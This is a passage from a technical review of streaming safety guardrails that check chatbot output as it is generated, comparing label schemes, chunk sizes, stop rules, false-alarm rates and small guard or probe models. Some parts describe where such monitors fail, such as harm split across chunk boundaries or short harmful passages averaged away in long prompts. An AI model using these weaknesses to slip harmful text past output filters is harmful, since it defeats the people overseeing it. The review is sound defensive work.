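|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
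| Median | 90.1% | 3.6% | 6.3% | 4.8% |
| Maximum | 95.1% | 1.2% | 3.8% | 6.8% |
| Minimum | 82.5% | 9.0% | 8.6% | 4.1% |

With the maximum, a single bad continuation out of 16 gives a prefix a high target. In the example, the target would rise from 0.40 to 0.9 and the answer would be cut off at "However,". The classifier trained this way stopped more responses on time but raised the false positive rate by half. At these rates, among 10,000 responses, 100 of them unsafe, it would stop two or three more unsafe ones on time and wrongly stop about 230 more safe ones. Ordinary safe responses would cause fewer false alarms than this deliberately difficult set, but the mean still looks like the better choice for most services.

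The results also depended on which model wrote the continuations. The classifier stopped 93.8% of the unsafe responses on time when Llama 3 8B wrote all the continuations, and 85.9% when Qwen2.5 7B did. The expected harm from a prefix therefore has no single correct value, and no human annotator could check a value by reading the text. The judge's mistakes also pass into the targets.

Sampling takes a lot of compute here too, but the classifier does not need a target at every token. A version with targets at only about one token in eight performed about as well as the main one. For a 300-token response, this reduces the number of continuations from 4,800 to about 600.

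Kavumba and colleagues list portability as another advantage. Their targets apply to stretches of text, so they could reuse targets made with Llama 3's tokenizer to train Gemma and Qwen models. Onset labels refer to token numbers in one tokenizer, but the benefit is minor because a developer could also record an onset as a position in the text.

### Detecting harm or forecasting it

The main argument for forecasting is that detection comes too late if the user sees each token immediately. Kavumba and colleagues give the example of a response that begins "To build a bomb, first you must". A classifier trained to detect the onset of harmful content may still label this safe, because the text contains no instructions yet. It can react only after the instructions begin, when the user has already seen some of them. A forecasting classifier can stop the response before the first instruction.

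The argument for detection is that when a detector correctly stops a response, the operator can point to something unsafe in it. A response stopped because of a forecast may contain only a harmless sentence that resembled the beginning of something worse. *FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a streaming guard that may block the phrase "how to overdose" at its last word, even if the response is about preventing overdoses.

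Even a perfect forecaster would stop some harmless responses. If its scores were exact probabilities and it stopped every response that reached 0.5, up to half of the stopped responses would have ended harmlessly. Raising the threshold to 0.9 would reduce that share to at most one in ten, but the stops would come later and lose much of their advantage over detection. Real forecasts also reflect the behavior of the models that wrote the sampled continuations. If a chatbot with better safety training followed "However," with a warning where Llama 3 would have given instructions, StreamGuard would overstate the danger.

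Forecasting can also reduce wrongful refusals. In FreoStream, a small version of Qwen3Guard-Stream scores every token, and an unsafe verdict triggers a second pass by the same network with some additional trained weights. This pass summarises how the response will probably continue, reasons about the whole and gives its own verdict. The system stops the response only if both verdicts are unsafe. Wang and colleagues tested it on four sets of sensitive but harmless requests, with GPT-4o as the chatbot and GPT-5 judging which responses had been wrongly refused. The average refusal rate was 7.2% for FreoStream, compared with 28.4% for the original guard and 28.7% for FreoStream without the second pass. The second pass hardly weakened protection against jailbreak attacks, which succeeded 12.5% of the time with it and 12.0% without it.

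These results show that a second pass removes many false alarms, but not that the forecast is responsible. The comparison removed the whole second pass, including the reasoning and the new verdict, so a second pass that reasoned only about the existing text might have done as well. A larger guard also reduces false alarms. The 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard-Stream wrongly refused 11.4% without any second pass. Because the second pass runs in parallel with the stream and can write up to 1,024 tokens, a harmful response may continue for some time before the system stops it.

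None of these papers compares all four kinds of label using the same network and training responses, so the effect of the label alone is unknown. StreamGuard stops slightly more unsafe responses on time than Qwen3Guard-Stream, but they also differ in underlying model and training data.

Whether an operator can fairly stop a response for what it might become depends on how much a mistaken stop would harm the user. Someone asking about the signs of an overdose may need the answer urgently, so cutting it off after a harmless sentence could do harm. One sentence too many of instructions for a chemical weapon may be serious, and few people have an innocent need for the rest. A low threshold for stopping responses about weapons and a high one for medical topics would reflect this difference better than a single threshold.

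Instead of stopping the response, the operator can have the software hold back each sentence until the classifier has passed it. A detector can then catch the first unsafe sentence before the user sees any of it, which greatly weakens the case for forecasting. The operator could also combine detection and forecasting. A high forecast would make the software start holding back sentences, and the response would end only if the detector found harm already present in the text. A mistaken forecast would then briefly delay the answer instead of ending it.

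## How much text should be checked at a time, and when should generation stop?

An operator who holds text back until a classifier has passed it has to decide how much to hold. A larger piece gives the classifier more to go on, but the user waits longer for the first words. If the operator shows text immediately instead, a larger piece lets more unsafe text appear before the next check. This table gives both costs for a 300-token response at 50 tokens a second, leaving out the time that the check itself takes:

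| Text per check | Checks | Extra wait for the first text, if held back | Average unsafe tokens on screen when the check starts, if shown at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 300 | None | 1 |
| 10 tokens | 30 | 0.2 s | 5 or 6 |
| 50 tokens | 6 | 1 s | About 25 |
| 200 tokens | 2 | 4 s | About 100 |
| The whole response | 1 | 6 s | About 150 |

The last column assumes that unsafe text is equally likely to start anywhere in the piece and that everything after that point is unsafe. A 50-token chunk takes about a second to fill, so the first text is delayed by about a second plus the time the check takes. If the check takes 0.2 seconds, the user sees the first words about 1.5 seconds after the request instead of 0.3. Later checks can run while the chatbot writes the next chunk, so they cause no further pauses, but the text appears in bursts a second apart.

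Checking every token minimizes both the delay in detecting harm and the user's exposure to it. *ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues for checking each token before its release, because a check at the end of a chunk comes late and exposes the user to harm if the operator has already shown the text. Yu and colleagues object that a fragment of a sentence carries too little meaning. They argue that token-level guards give unstable verdicts and frequent false positives, especially on long reasoning texts where evidence of harm builds up gradually. They also argue that the operator has to call the guard too often.

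Scoring every token takes little extra computation if the guard is causal and caches its state. Such a guard also sees all the earlier text, so it lacks only the rest of the current sentence. An operator could therefore score every token but act only on the score at the end of each sentence. Intermediate schedules are also possible, and PGuard, for example, scores every tenth token.

### SentGuard's waiting buffer

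Yu and colleagues built SentGuard to check a response sentence by sentence without pausing the chatbot. It works as follows:

1. The chatbot writes its first sentence into a buffer that the user can't see.
2. While the chatbot writes the second sentence, SentGuard reads the prompt and the first sentence and gives a verdict.
3. If the verdict is "safe", the software shows the first sentence. Once the second is complete, SentGuard reads both sentences together, and so on.
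4. If the verdict is "unsafe", the software stops the response or replaces the rest with a refusal, before the user has seen the latest sentence.

These "sentences" are only about ten tokens long because the software cuts the text at commas as well as at periods, question marks and exclamation marks. It also cuts at the periods inside decimal numbers and web addresses. A list or block of code without these marks would stay in the buffer until the end of the response, so a live service would also need a maximum chunk length.

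SentGuard is a 4-billion-parameter language model that writes its verdict as text, starting with the safety label so that the software can act on it before reading the rest. Yu and colleagues measured an average of 36 milliseconds per call. They replayed test responses at different speeds to estimate how much the checks would delay the end of an average response, which has 160 tokens in 16 chunks. If the chatbot paused for every check, the delay would be 576 milliseconds. With the buffer, it is only 36 milliseconds at speeds of up to 160 tokens a second, because each check except the last finishes before the next chunk is ready. At 320 tokens a second, the checks fall slightly behind and the delay grows to about 100 milliseconds. These estimates leave out the initial wait for the first chunk, which is about 200 milliseconds at 50 tokens a second. Calls may also take longer when the guard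 serves many users at once.

To train SentGuard, the team created StreamSafe, a dataset of about 8,900 full conversations and 52,600 partial ones that covers eight categories of harm. Some conversations come from the existing Aegis 2.0 dataset, and the team generated the rest by sending simulated harmful requests to language models. For each unsafe response, the team found the first sentence with evidence of harm. It labeled up to two prefixes from before that sentence as safe, and up to three prefixes from just after the response became unsafe, plus the whole response, as unsafe. SentGuard therefore learns to detect the sentence where harm begins. On WildGuardTest, a version trained only on full conversations caught 61% of unsafe responses within their first two sentences, while a version also trained on prefixes caught 89%.

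The team compared SentGuard with other guards on five test sets. The table shows the share of unsafe responses caught within the first two sentences, and the share of safe responses flagged at any point, for SentGuard and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream:

| Test set | Caught early, SentGuard | Caught early, Qwen3Guard-Stream | False positives, SentGuard | False positives, Qwen3Guard-Stream |
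|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 83.5% | 76.6% | 7.9% | 10.8% |
| Safe-RLHF | 98.3% | 92.0% | 15.2% | 15.3% |
| XSTest | 92.3% | 89.7% | 4.6% | 3.8% |
| WildGuardTest | 88.7% | 52.8% | 4.5% | 4.0% |
| StreamSafe | 89.8% | 36.9% | 4.8% | 12.6% |
| Average | 90.5% | 69.6% | 7.4% | 9.3% |

SentGuard caught more unsafe responses early than Qwen3Guard-Stream on every test set. Stopping generation at its first unsafe verdict would have saved 64 to 451 tokens per unsafe response, depending on the test set. Its lower false-positive rate comes mostly from StreamSafe, whose training portion was used to train it. On the other four sets, the false-positive rate averaged 8.1% for SentGuard and 8.5% for Qwen3Guard-Stream.

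The team ran every guard at the ends of sentences, so the experiment compares two guards on the same schedule. It cannot show whether checking by sentence is better than checking by token, or whether verdicts in the middle of a sentence are unstable. The measure of early detection also counts sentences from the start of the response, not from where the harmful content begins, so a guard that flags a harmless opening gets full credit if the response turns harmful later.

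### Chunks in deployed software

Much of the software that companies use today checks fixed amounts of text. NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's toolkit for adding checks to a chatbot, has three main settings for streamed responses. The chunk size is the number of new tokens per check. The context size is the number of earlier tokens that the check reads again, and a setting called `stream_first` determines whether the user gets the text before the check. NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* lists the defaults and two alternatives:

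| Setting | Default | For low latency | For safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chunk size | 200 tokens | 50 tokens | 300 tokens |
| Context size | 50 tokens | 20 tokens | 75 tokens |
| Text shown before the check | Yes | Yes | No |

With the default settings, the first check reads tokens 1 to 200 and the second reads tokens 151 to 400. The overlap lets the classifier see all of a sentence that crosses the boundary. For a 1,000-token response, five checks process 1,200 tokens in total, whereas re-reading the full prefix every 200 tokens would process 3,000.

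The drawback is that each check excludes all text before the overlap. If a response names a chemical at token 100 and explains how to misuse it at token 380, no single check covers both passages. SentGuard avoids this problem by reading the whole prefix each time. NVIDIA's *Stream Smarter and Safer* recommends chunks of 200 to 256 tokens for checks that need more context, such as those for made-up facts, and says that 128-token chunks reduce the delay but may miss violations that cross a boundary.

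In the 300-token example from the start, the unsafe content begins at token 60 and a check takes 0.2 seconds. Under the default settings, the first check starts at token 200, when 141 unsafe tokens are already on the screen, and about ten more appear before the verdict. Under the low-latency settings, the check that covers the start of the unsafe content begins at token 100, and the user sees about 51 unsafe tokens. The safety settings expose no unsafe tokens, but a 300-token chunk contains the entire response, so the user waits as long as they would for a full-response check. An operator who wants to hold text back would do better with much smaller chunks.

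NVIDIA's accounts of `stream_first` differ. On the configuration page, the software fills a whole chunk before it sends any text, even when the setting is on. In the earlier article, the user receives tokens as the model generates them. NVIDIA's *Working with Streaming Output* reports an average time to first token of 0.55 seconds with the default streaming settings and 3.68 seconds without streaming. The 0.55-second figure fits immediate release better, unless the model generated 200 tokens in about that time. NVIDIA is clear that unsafe text may already have reached the user when a check fails, and that the application must handle it.

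The large cloud services offer the same choice, but AWS and Microsoft hold text back by default. In its asynchronous mode, Amazon Bedrock sends each chunk immediately, scans it in the background and blocks later chunks if it finds a violation. AWS does not support masking sensitive information in this mode, presumably because Bedrock cannot mask a phone number it has already sent. For Bedrock's agents, AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026) gives a default interval of 50 characters between guardrail calls, or about 12 tokens, which is close to the length of SentGuard's chunks.

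Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service also has an asynchronous filter. In *Content streaming*, Microsoft guarantees a signal within about 1,000 characters of the violation, which is roughly 250 tokens, or five seconds of text at 50 tokens a second. In a sample log, a user asks for the lyrics to "Hey Jude", and the signal that ends the stream refers to almost 1,000 characters of text. Microsoft recommends the asynchronous filter for internal development tools and creative writing, if the application can remove text from the screen. It recommends the default for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries. A voice assistant has even more reason to hold text back, because it cannot remove a sentence the user has already heard.

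### Three rules for stopping

The simplest rule is to stop generation at the first unsafe verdict. *NExT-Guard* (2026) counts a response as unsafe if its streaming guard triggers at any time. The Qwen Team's rule requires two unsafe verdicts in a row, so a single stray verdict doesn't stop generation. Kavumba and colleagues adopted this rule for StreamGuard.

Li and colleagues use a third rule for SCM, called delay-k, which stops the response at the k-th flagged token, whether or not the flagged tokens are consecutive. Suppose a guard flags tokens 59, 61, 62 and 70. The first-verdict rule stops the response at token 59, the two-in-a-row rule stops it at token 62, and delay-4 stops it at token 70.

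A higher k makes a false alarm less likely and a miss more likely. When Li and colleagues raised k from 1 to 10, SCM's precision rose from about 0.84 to 0.98 and its recall fell from about 0.99 to 0.91. About 44% of the responses in their dataset are harmful, so these figures imply that the false positive rate fell from about 15% to 1.5%. The effect on an ordinary service, where most responses are safe, would be large. Among 10,000 responses, 100 of them unsafe, the operator would see roughly these results:

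| Rule | Unsafe responses stopped | Safe responses wrongly stopped |
|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 99 of 100 | About 1,500 of 9,900 |
| k = 10 | 91 of 100 | About 150 of 9,900 |

The higher setting also lets users see more harmful text if the operator shows text immediately. About one word in three is labeled harmful in the dataset's harmful responses, so ten flags could take about 30 words to accumulate. Li and colleagues suggest a small k for children's content and a larger one for customer service, where wrongly stopped answers annoy users.

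### How false alarms add up

Token-level checks need a stop rule because even a very accurate classifier makes mistakes if it gives hundreds of verdicts per response. Suppose it wrongly flags one safe token in 10,000, and that its errors are independent of each other. The chance of at least one false alarm in a safe response of n tokens is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^n

If a classifier checks every token and wrongly flags one safe token in 10,000, with independent errors, it will stop 4.9% of safe 500-token responses and 39% of safe 5,000-token responses. To stop only 1% of safe 500-token responses, it could wrongly flag only about one token in 50,000. Checking at the end of every 20-token sentence would give 25 verdicts instead of 500, so the classifier could be wrong once in 500 verdicts and still stop only 4.9% of safe responses. This favors checking larger pieces, whether or not fragments carry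 enough meaning to classify.

If the errors were independent, requiring two unsafe verdicts in a row would almost eliminate false alarms. The chance that both tokens in a given adjacent pair are wrongly flagged would be one in 100 million. A 500-token response has 499 such pairs, so about five responses in a million would be wrongly stopped.

Real errors are not independent. The verdicts at tokens 59 and 60 rest on almost the same text, so a passage that misleads the classifier at one token will probably mislead it at the next. Training can strengthen the link. Wei and colleagues penalize their classifier whenever its risk score falls from one token to the next:

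L_mono = average of max(p_(t−1) − p_t, 0)

Here p_t is the score at token t. A classifier trained this way tends to keep its score high after a false alarm, so the second verdict adds little information.

To see the effect, keep the error rate at one token in 10,000 but let the errors come in runs that average ten tokens, with a 90% chance at each token that the run continues. A run then starts only about once in 100,000 tokens. For a safe response of 500 tokens, the chances of a wrongful stop are:

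| Stop rule | Independent errors | Errors in runs |
|---|---|---|
| First unsafe verdict | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| Two anywhere (delay-2) | 0.12% | 0.45% |
| Two in a row | 0.0005% | 0.45% |

Correlation makes the first-verdict rule much safer than the simple calculation suggests, but it removes most of the benefit of waiting for a second verdict. If errors come in long runs, the operator has to wait longer, raise the threshold or check with a different classifier.

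SCM's results suggest that its errors cluster. If errors were independent, a classifier that wrongly flagged at least one token in 15% of safe responses would almost never flag ten in the same response. SCM apparently did so in about 1.5% of safe responses, a tenth of those with any flag. Some safe responses evidently trigger repeated errors, perhaps because of their topic. An operator therefore cannot calculate the false positive rate from the error rate per token, and has to measure it on complete safe responses of realistic length, with the stop rule switched on.

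Waiting for a second verdict before stopping generation takes longer when the guard checks larger chunks. If the model generates 50 tokens per second, the extra wait is 0.02 seconds when the guard scores every token and 0.2 seconds when it scores chunks of ten. With NVIDIA's default chunks, the wait would be four seconds, during which the user could receive another 200 unsafe tokens. NeMo Guardrails ends the stream at the first failed check, so a single false alarm is enough to cut off a good answer.

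## How small can a separate guard model be?

A guard that scores every token uses about as much computation per token as a chatbot of the same size. Adding an 8-billion-parameter guard to an 8-billion-parameter chatbot therefore roughly doubles the computation, while a 0.8-billion-parameter guard adds about a tenth. The guard's weights also take up memory, which rules out large guards on phones and cheap servers.

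### Four ways to shrink a guard

The simplest way to build a small guard is to train a small language model as one. Kavumba and colleagues did this with a version of Google's Gemma that has 0.3 billion parameters. The drawback is that a small model encodes less information about the world, and about most languages, before its safety training begins.

Distillation trains a small model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. For *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) had the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama Guard 3 label about 97,000 prompts, which took roughly eight hours. They then trained students with 4 million to 500 million parameters on those labels. Students also learn the teacher's mistakes. Because Llama Guard often missed personal data, the researchers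 added that label to 1,711 examples themselves.

Pruning removes parts of a network, and lower numerical precision, or quantization, stores each weight in fewer bits. Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4*, combined both with distillation to fit a guard onto a phone:

| Step | Size afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start with Llama 3.2 1B at 16 bits per weight | 2.8 GB |
| Remove 4 of the 16 layers and narrow the rest | 2.1 GB |
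| Store most of the weights in 4 bits | 0.9 GB |
| Store the table of input tokens in 4 bits | 0.5 GB |
| Cut the output vocabulary from 128,000 tokens to 20 | 0.4 GB |

The team chose which layers to remove by measuring how much each one changes the hidden state. The last step is possible because this guard outputs only "safe", "unsafe", category numbers and a few separators.

A 4-bit weight can take only 16 values. The team divided the weights into groups of 256 and rounded each weight θ to

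Q(θ) = s × clip(round(θ/s), −8, 7), with s = max|θ| / 7.5

where max|θ| is the largest weight in the group, ignoring signs, and clip keeps the whole number between −8 and 7. If the largest weight is 0.30, s is 0.04, and a weight of 0.13 becomes 3 × 0.04 = 0.12. The team applied the rounding during training so that the network could adapt to it. Learning from the output probabilities of an 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard raised F1 by another 1.3 points.

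On Meta's internal English test, the 0.4 GB guard had an F1 of 0.904, compared with 0.899 for the uncompressed 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 and 0.939 for the 8-billion-parameter version. Their false positive rates were 8.4%, 9.0% and 4.0%, respectively. Compression caused no measurable loss in English, but both small guards wrongly flagged about twice as much safe text as the large one.

Testing a compressed model only on familiar material can understate the damage from compression. Khan and Tiwari (*Sirius-Tiamat*, 2026) compressed a 421-million-parameter classifier built for general decisions rather than safety, and counted how many of its answers changed. Rounding to 4 bits changed 4.3% of answers on data like its training data and 21.4% on outside exam questions. Removing six layers changed 0.9% of answers on the familiar data and 9.1% on the exam questions. The original model was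 close to guessing on the exam questions, so its answers there were easy to change. The result is still relevant to guard models because they also must classify text unlike their training data.

Removing layers also distorted the classifier's confidence. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy rose from 5.9 to 39.2 percentage points, even though few answers on familiar data changed. Dividing the raw scores by one fitted constant reduced the gap to 3.6 points. An operator who prunes a guard should therefore set its threshold again.

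### StreamGuard from 0.3 to 8 billion parameters

Published guards usually differ in training data as well as size, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of size. StreamGuard allows a better comparison because Kavumba and colleagues trained seven versions on the same responses and tested them with the same stop rule. The table also includes three sizes of Qwen3Guard-Stream in its strict reading. F1 is the average over six sets of responses. The false positive rate comes from XSTest's safe responses, which share vocabulary with unsafe requests. The last column comes from 813 unsafe responses in the Qwen Team's timing test.

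| Guard | Parameters | Response F1 | False positive rate | Unsafe responses missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StreamGuard (Gemma 3) | 0.3B | 75.3 | 11.6% | 4.8% |
| StreamGuard (Gemma 3) | 1B | 81.3 | 5.2% | 3.5% |
| StreamGuard (Qwen3) | 0.6B | 79.4 | 7.2% | 4.7% |
| StreamGuard (Qwen3) | 1.7B | 80.1 | 8.2% | 3.9% |
| StreamGuard (Llama 3) | 1B | 80.2 | 6.3% | 5.5% |
| StreamGuard (Llama 3) | 3B | 81.0 | 6.0% | 4.8% |
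| StreamGuard (Llama 3) | 8B | 81.9 | 4.5% | 4.9% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 0.6B | 78.8 | 7.1% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 4B | 81.0 | 4.9% | 6.3% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 8B | 80.4 | 4.6% | 7.9% |

Above about 1 billion parameters, size helps only a little. The 8-billion Llama version scores 1.7 F1 points higher than the 1-billion one, and the 8-billion Qwen3Guard-Stream scores slightly lower than the 4-billion one. The base model matters about as much as size, since the 1-billion Gemma version scores higher than the 3-billion Llama version. Scores drop more below 1 billion parameters. The smallest Gemma version scores 6 points lower than the next one up and wrongly flags more than twice as many sensitive but safe responses.

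The smallest guard misses about as many unsafe responses as the largest, 4.8% compared with 4.9%. It seems to have learned what harmful text looks like but not how to tell it from harmless text on the same subject. Consistent with this, its F1 is 11 points lower than the 1-billion-parameter Gemma version's on XSTest and 9 points lower on WildGuardTest, but only 2 points lower on BeaverTails. Part of this difference arises because about one response in six is unsafe in the first two sets, compared with 57% in BeaverTails, so the same rise in false positives lowers F1 more in those two sets.

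The evidence for a sharp drop below 1 billion parameters comes mostly from one model, which also varied more between training runs than the larger Gemma version. The smaller differences in the table are even less certain. XSTest has only about 370 safe responses, so the gap between 6.3% and 4.5% is six or seven responses.

### HaloGuard 2.0

HaloGuard 2.0, which Lenin and colleagues released in 2026, is a streaming guard with 0.8 billion parameters that scores every response token with a classification head. It needs less memory for long responses than an ordinary transformer because 18 of its 24 layers are recurrent. These layers summarize all earlier text in a fixed-size block of numbers, which they update at each token. Only the other six layers keep a key-value cache that grows with the text.

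On one H100 graphics processor, the guard scored 64 responses at once at a combined 2,705 tokens a second. That is about 42 tokens a second for each response, slightly too slow to keep up with a chatbot that writes 50. Scoring one response alone was only a little faster, because software overhead takes up most of the time at that scale.

The team first trained the guard on about 478,500 responses, which it organized by a written list of 46 safety policies. In 98% of the unsafe responses, the harm began at the first token. A guard could therefore do well in training by judging the prompt and ignoring the response. To find out whether it did, the team wrote 332 pairs of responses, each with one safe and one unsafe answer to the same prompt:

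| Guard's verdicts on the pair | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Flagged only the unsafe response | 13.9% |
| Flagged both | 45.8% |
| Flagged neither | 40.4% |
| Flagged only the safe response | 0% |

This guard never flagged only the safe response, so its output probably depended on the prompt. A guard that classified the responses inaccurately would sometimes have made that mistake.

The team then trained a copy of the guard on another 106,000 responses, with a safe and an unsafe answer to each prompt. About half of the unsafe answers began harmlessly. The released guard's weights are the average of the two networks' weights. Its F1 over the six response sets is 83.6, up from 72.8 before the correction. The best Qwen3Guard-Stream model scores 81.0, and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Gen, which reads complete responses, also scores 83.6.

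These scores probably overstate HaloGuard 2.0's performance. Its developers designed the second round of training data partly around the guard's mistakes on the same six test sets, and they also used those sets to choose its thresholds. When they chose the thresholds on one half of each set and tested on the other, F1 was still 83.3, but that doesn't correct for having used the test sets to design the training data. On WildGuardTest, the guard misses 30% of unsafe responses.

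Averaging the two networks also made the guard worse at catching harm that starts partway through a response. In an earlier round of training, the equal average caught 48% of such cases, while the corrected copy alone caught 73%. The team preferred the average because its F1 was higher, 81.0 compared with 76.3. An operator who mainly wants to stop responses that turn harmful partway through might prefer the corrected copy.

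### Shieldstral

HaloGuard 2.0 and StreamGuard apply the policy they learned in training. Shieldstral, a 3-billion-parameter guard that the French company Mistral released in August 2026, takes its policy from the operator as a yes-or-no question, such as "Does this content promote physical violence?". According to Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral*, it runs on a single graphics card with 16 GB of memory. The guard reads the question and the text in one run and compares its raw scores for the words "yes" and "no":

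score = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

The network needed more than ordinary safety data to adapt to new policies. In *Shieldstral*, Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026) first trained it on public datasets. When they tested it on categories it had not seen, it found fewer than half of the violations, and its F1 was 61.1. They then had a language model rewrite safe texts so that each broke one policy but not a similar one. For example, a text about kidnapping might be paired with a question about physical violence, to which the right answer is "no". Adding these examples raised F1 to 84.4, and averaging several trained versions raised it to 88.7.

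On the final test, Shieldstral scored 91.3, while OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard, which has 20 billion parameters and reasons before answering, scored 94.1. A guard with 3 billion parameters can therefore follow unfamiliar policies nearly as well as one almost seven times its size, at least on short, artificial test cases.

Shieldstral's developers do not describe training or testing it on partial responses, and Lenin and colleagues classify it as a full-response guard. Its network is causal and the question comes before the text, so an operator could submit a growing response and reuse the key-value cache. However, its accuracy on partial responses is unknown, and other classifiers trained only on complete responses produced many false alarms when Li and colleagues ran them on partial ones. Each additional policy also needs its own question and run.

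### Prompt Guard and other very small models

Much smaller models exist, but most of them do a different job. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes Meta's Prompt Guard, an 86-million-parameter model designed to detect prompt attacks, which are inputs that try to make a chatbot ignore its instructions. A plain request for help building a weapon is not a prompt attack, so Prompt Guard isn't designed to catch it.

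Prompt Guard's speed is weak evidence of how fast a response guard could be. It reads a finished input once, but because it is a bidirectional encoder, it would have to re-read a growing response at every check. It also detects attempts to manipulate the chatbot, while a response guard has to recognize dangerous content on many subjects, often from small differences in detail.

Prompt Guard's labels need careful interpretation even on inputs. *PromptShield* (2025), which presents another attack detector, reports that Prompt Guard labeled harmless inputs such as "hello!" as injections. Prompt Guard's developers explained that its "jailbreak" label was closer to the usual meaning of prompt injection than its "injection" label. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) describes another small input screen, which classifies a numerical summary of the prompt. Attack families produced different score patterns, so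 one threshold did not suit them all.

Some small encoders classify responses. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) trained a 395-million-parameter encoder on the same data as a much larger guard that reasons before it answers. The encoder matched the larger guard with an average F1 of 82.9, though it reads at most 512 tokens. Na suggests that current benchmarks may be too easy to show the benefit of reasoning. If so, they may also understate the benefit of size.

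### What smaller guards lose first

Borderline cases seem to go first. The distilled guards of da Cruz Filho and colleagues show this for prompts. Category F1 measures whether a guard finds the right kind of harm in harmful prompts, and the last column gives the share of 600 harmless prompts, many of them chosen to look harmful, that each guard flagged:

| Guard | Parameters | Category F1 | Harmless prompts flagged |
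|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (teacher) | 8B | 0.556 | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5 student | 0.5B | 0.503 | 3.8% |
| DistilBERT student | 66M | 0.500 | 10.3% |
| MiniLM student | 22M | 0.499 | 20.7% |
| Word and letter counts | n/a | 0.529 | 25.2% |

The students have similar category F1 scores. A simple model that counts words and short letter sequences scores higher than the neural students, but it flags a quarter of the harmless prompts. The guards' false-alarm rates differ partly because some guards flag prompts more readily than others. DistilBERT also caught 77% of harmful prompts, compared with 71% for the 0.5-billion-parameter student, so a higher threshold would have reduced both its detection rate and its false alarms.

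*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a prompt guard with versions of 0.8 billion and 4 billion parameters. The larger version had a false positive rate of 3.5%, compared with 4.3% for the smaller one, and its average F1 was about one point higher. The developers attribute the gain to precision rather than recall. Khan and Tiwari found that compression mostly changed the decisions the original model had been least certain about.

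Shrinking a guard also reduces its accuracy in languages other than English, in some cases more than in English. Cutting Qwen3Guard-Stream from 4 billion to 0.6 billion parameters lowers its F1 by 2.2 points on English responses and by 4.9 points on a test in 17 languages. Compressing Llama Guard to run on phones did no harm in English. In eight other languages, though, the results of Fedorov and colleagues give the phone version an average false positive rate of 10.9%, compared with 8.1% for the ordinary 1-billion-parameter version and 4.0% for the 8-billion-parameter one.

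Training data can make up for some of this. A multilingual version of HaloGuard 2.0, also with 0.8 billion parameters, was trained on more than a million conversations in 17 languages. It reached an F1 of 83.1 on that test, compared with 75.8 for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream. HaloGuard's developers again used the model's mistakes on the test to design further training data. The model still missed 22% of unsafe responses in Hindi, compared with 5% in English.

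Performance on fine-grained categories depends less clearly on model size. In the distillation study, every guard performed poorly on harmful advice and non-violent crime, including the 8-billion-parameter teacher, which suggests that these categories are hard to separate. Performance on rare categories also depends on how developers weight the training data. Self-harm made up only about 1,300 of the 97,000 prompts. When da Cruz Filho and colleagues stopped giving rare categories extra weight, one 4-million-parameter student's F1 on self-harm fell from 0.57 to 0.20.

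## Can the model being checked supply the safety signal itself?

Even a small separate guard has to process text that the chatbot has already processed. A native guardrail avoids this by using the chatbot's hidden states, which already contain much information about the text's meaning, so a small classifier is enough. It also uses the chatbot's own tokens, so there is no tokenizer mismatch.

The simplest native guardrail is a linear probe, which applies the same formula as StreamGuard's classification head to the chatbot's hidden state. Qwen3-8B's hidden state has 4,096 entries, so the probe has only 4,097 learned parameters.

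If a probe classifies accurately, the hidden states must contain information related to harm. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of language models, stresses that this is only a correlation and does not show that the model uses the information. A guardrail can work whether or not the model uses it. But the probe may have learned something that merely accompanies harm in its training data, such as a topic, in which case it could fail on other data.

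Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, found a failure of this general kind. They trained probes to detect prompts that ask Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. The best probes were about as accurate as classifiers built on full Gemini models, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, but standard probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. One reason is that averaging scores over a long prompt can hide a short harmful passage. If ten consecutive tokens of a 10,000-token prompt score 5 and the rest score −1, the average is −0.99, which looks harmless, although the highest ten-token average is 5. They therefore designed probes that use the highest score or the highest average over a short window. Google has since deployed probes in Gemini. The study covers only prompts, where the whole text is available before the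 verdict.

### ShieldHead and its token labels

*ShieldHead* (Xuan, Mao and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to responses. Its classifier is a small network that takes the output of the chatbot's last layer as input, as does the part that picks the next token. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the classifier takes 0.4 milliseconds per token, while the chatbot itself takes 48.

The team had labels only for whole prompts and responses, so at first every token received the label of its text. In an unsafe response, even "the" started out as unsafe. To correct such labels during training, the team kept a prototype for each class, which is a running average of the hidden states that the classifier placed in that class most confidently. It then updated each token's label:

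new label = m × old label + (1 − m) × match with the unsafe prototype

The value of m fell from 0.98 to 0.5 during training. If the label for "the" starts at 1 and its match is 0.2, three updates with m at 0.5 lower the label to 0.6, then 0.4, then 0.3. Correcting the token labels raised average response F1 from 79.7 to 81.7, compared with 80.0 when no token labels were used.

With Google's Gemma 2 9B as the chatbot, ShieldHead had an average F1 of 84.3 on two sets of responses. WildGuard, a 7-billion-parameter guard trained on the same data, scored 84.1. ShieldHead scored 79.7 with Llama 3.1 8B and 83.6 with the 2-billion-parameter Gemma, so the chatbot's family mattered more than its size.

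These scores come from the last token of each response. To test predictions on individual tokens, Xuan and colleagues had people label the tokens in 30 conversations. ShieldHead reached an F1 of 84.7% on this set. About 65% of the tokens were unsafe, so a classifier that flagged every token would have reached an F1 of 79%.

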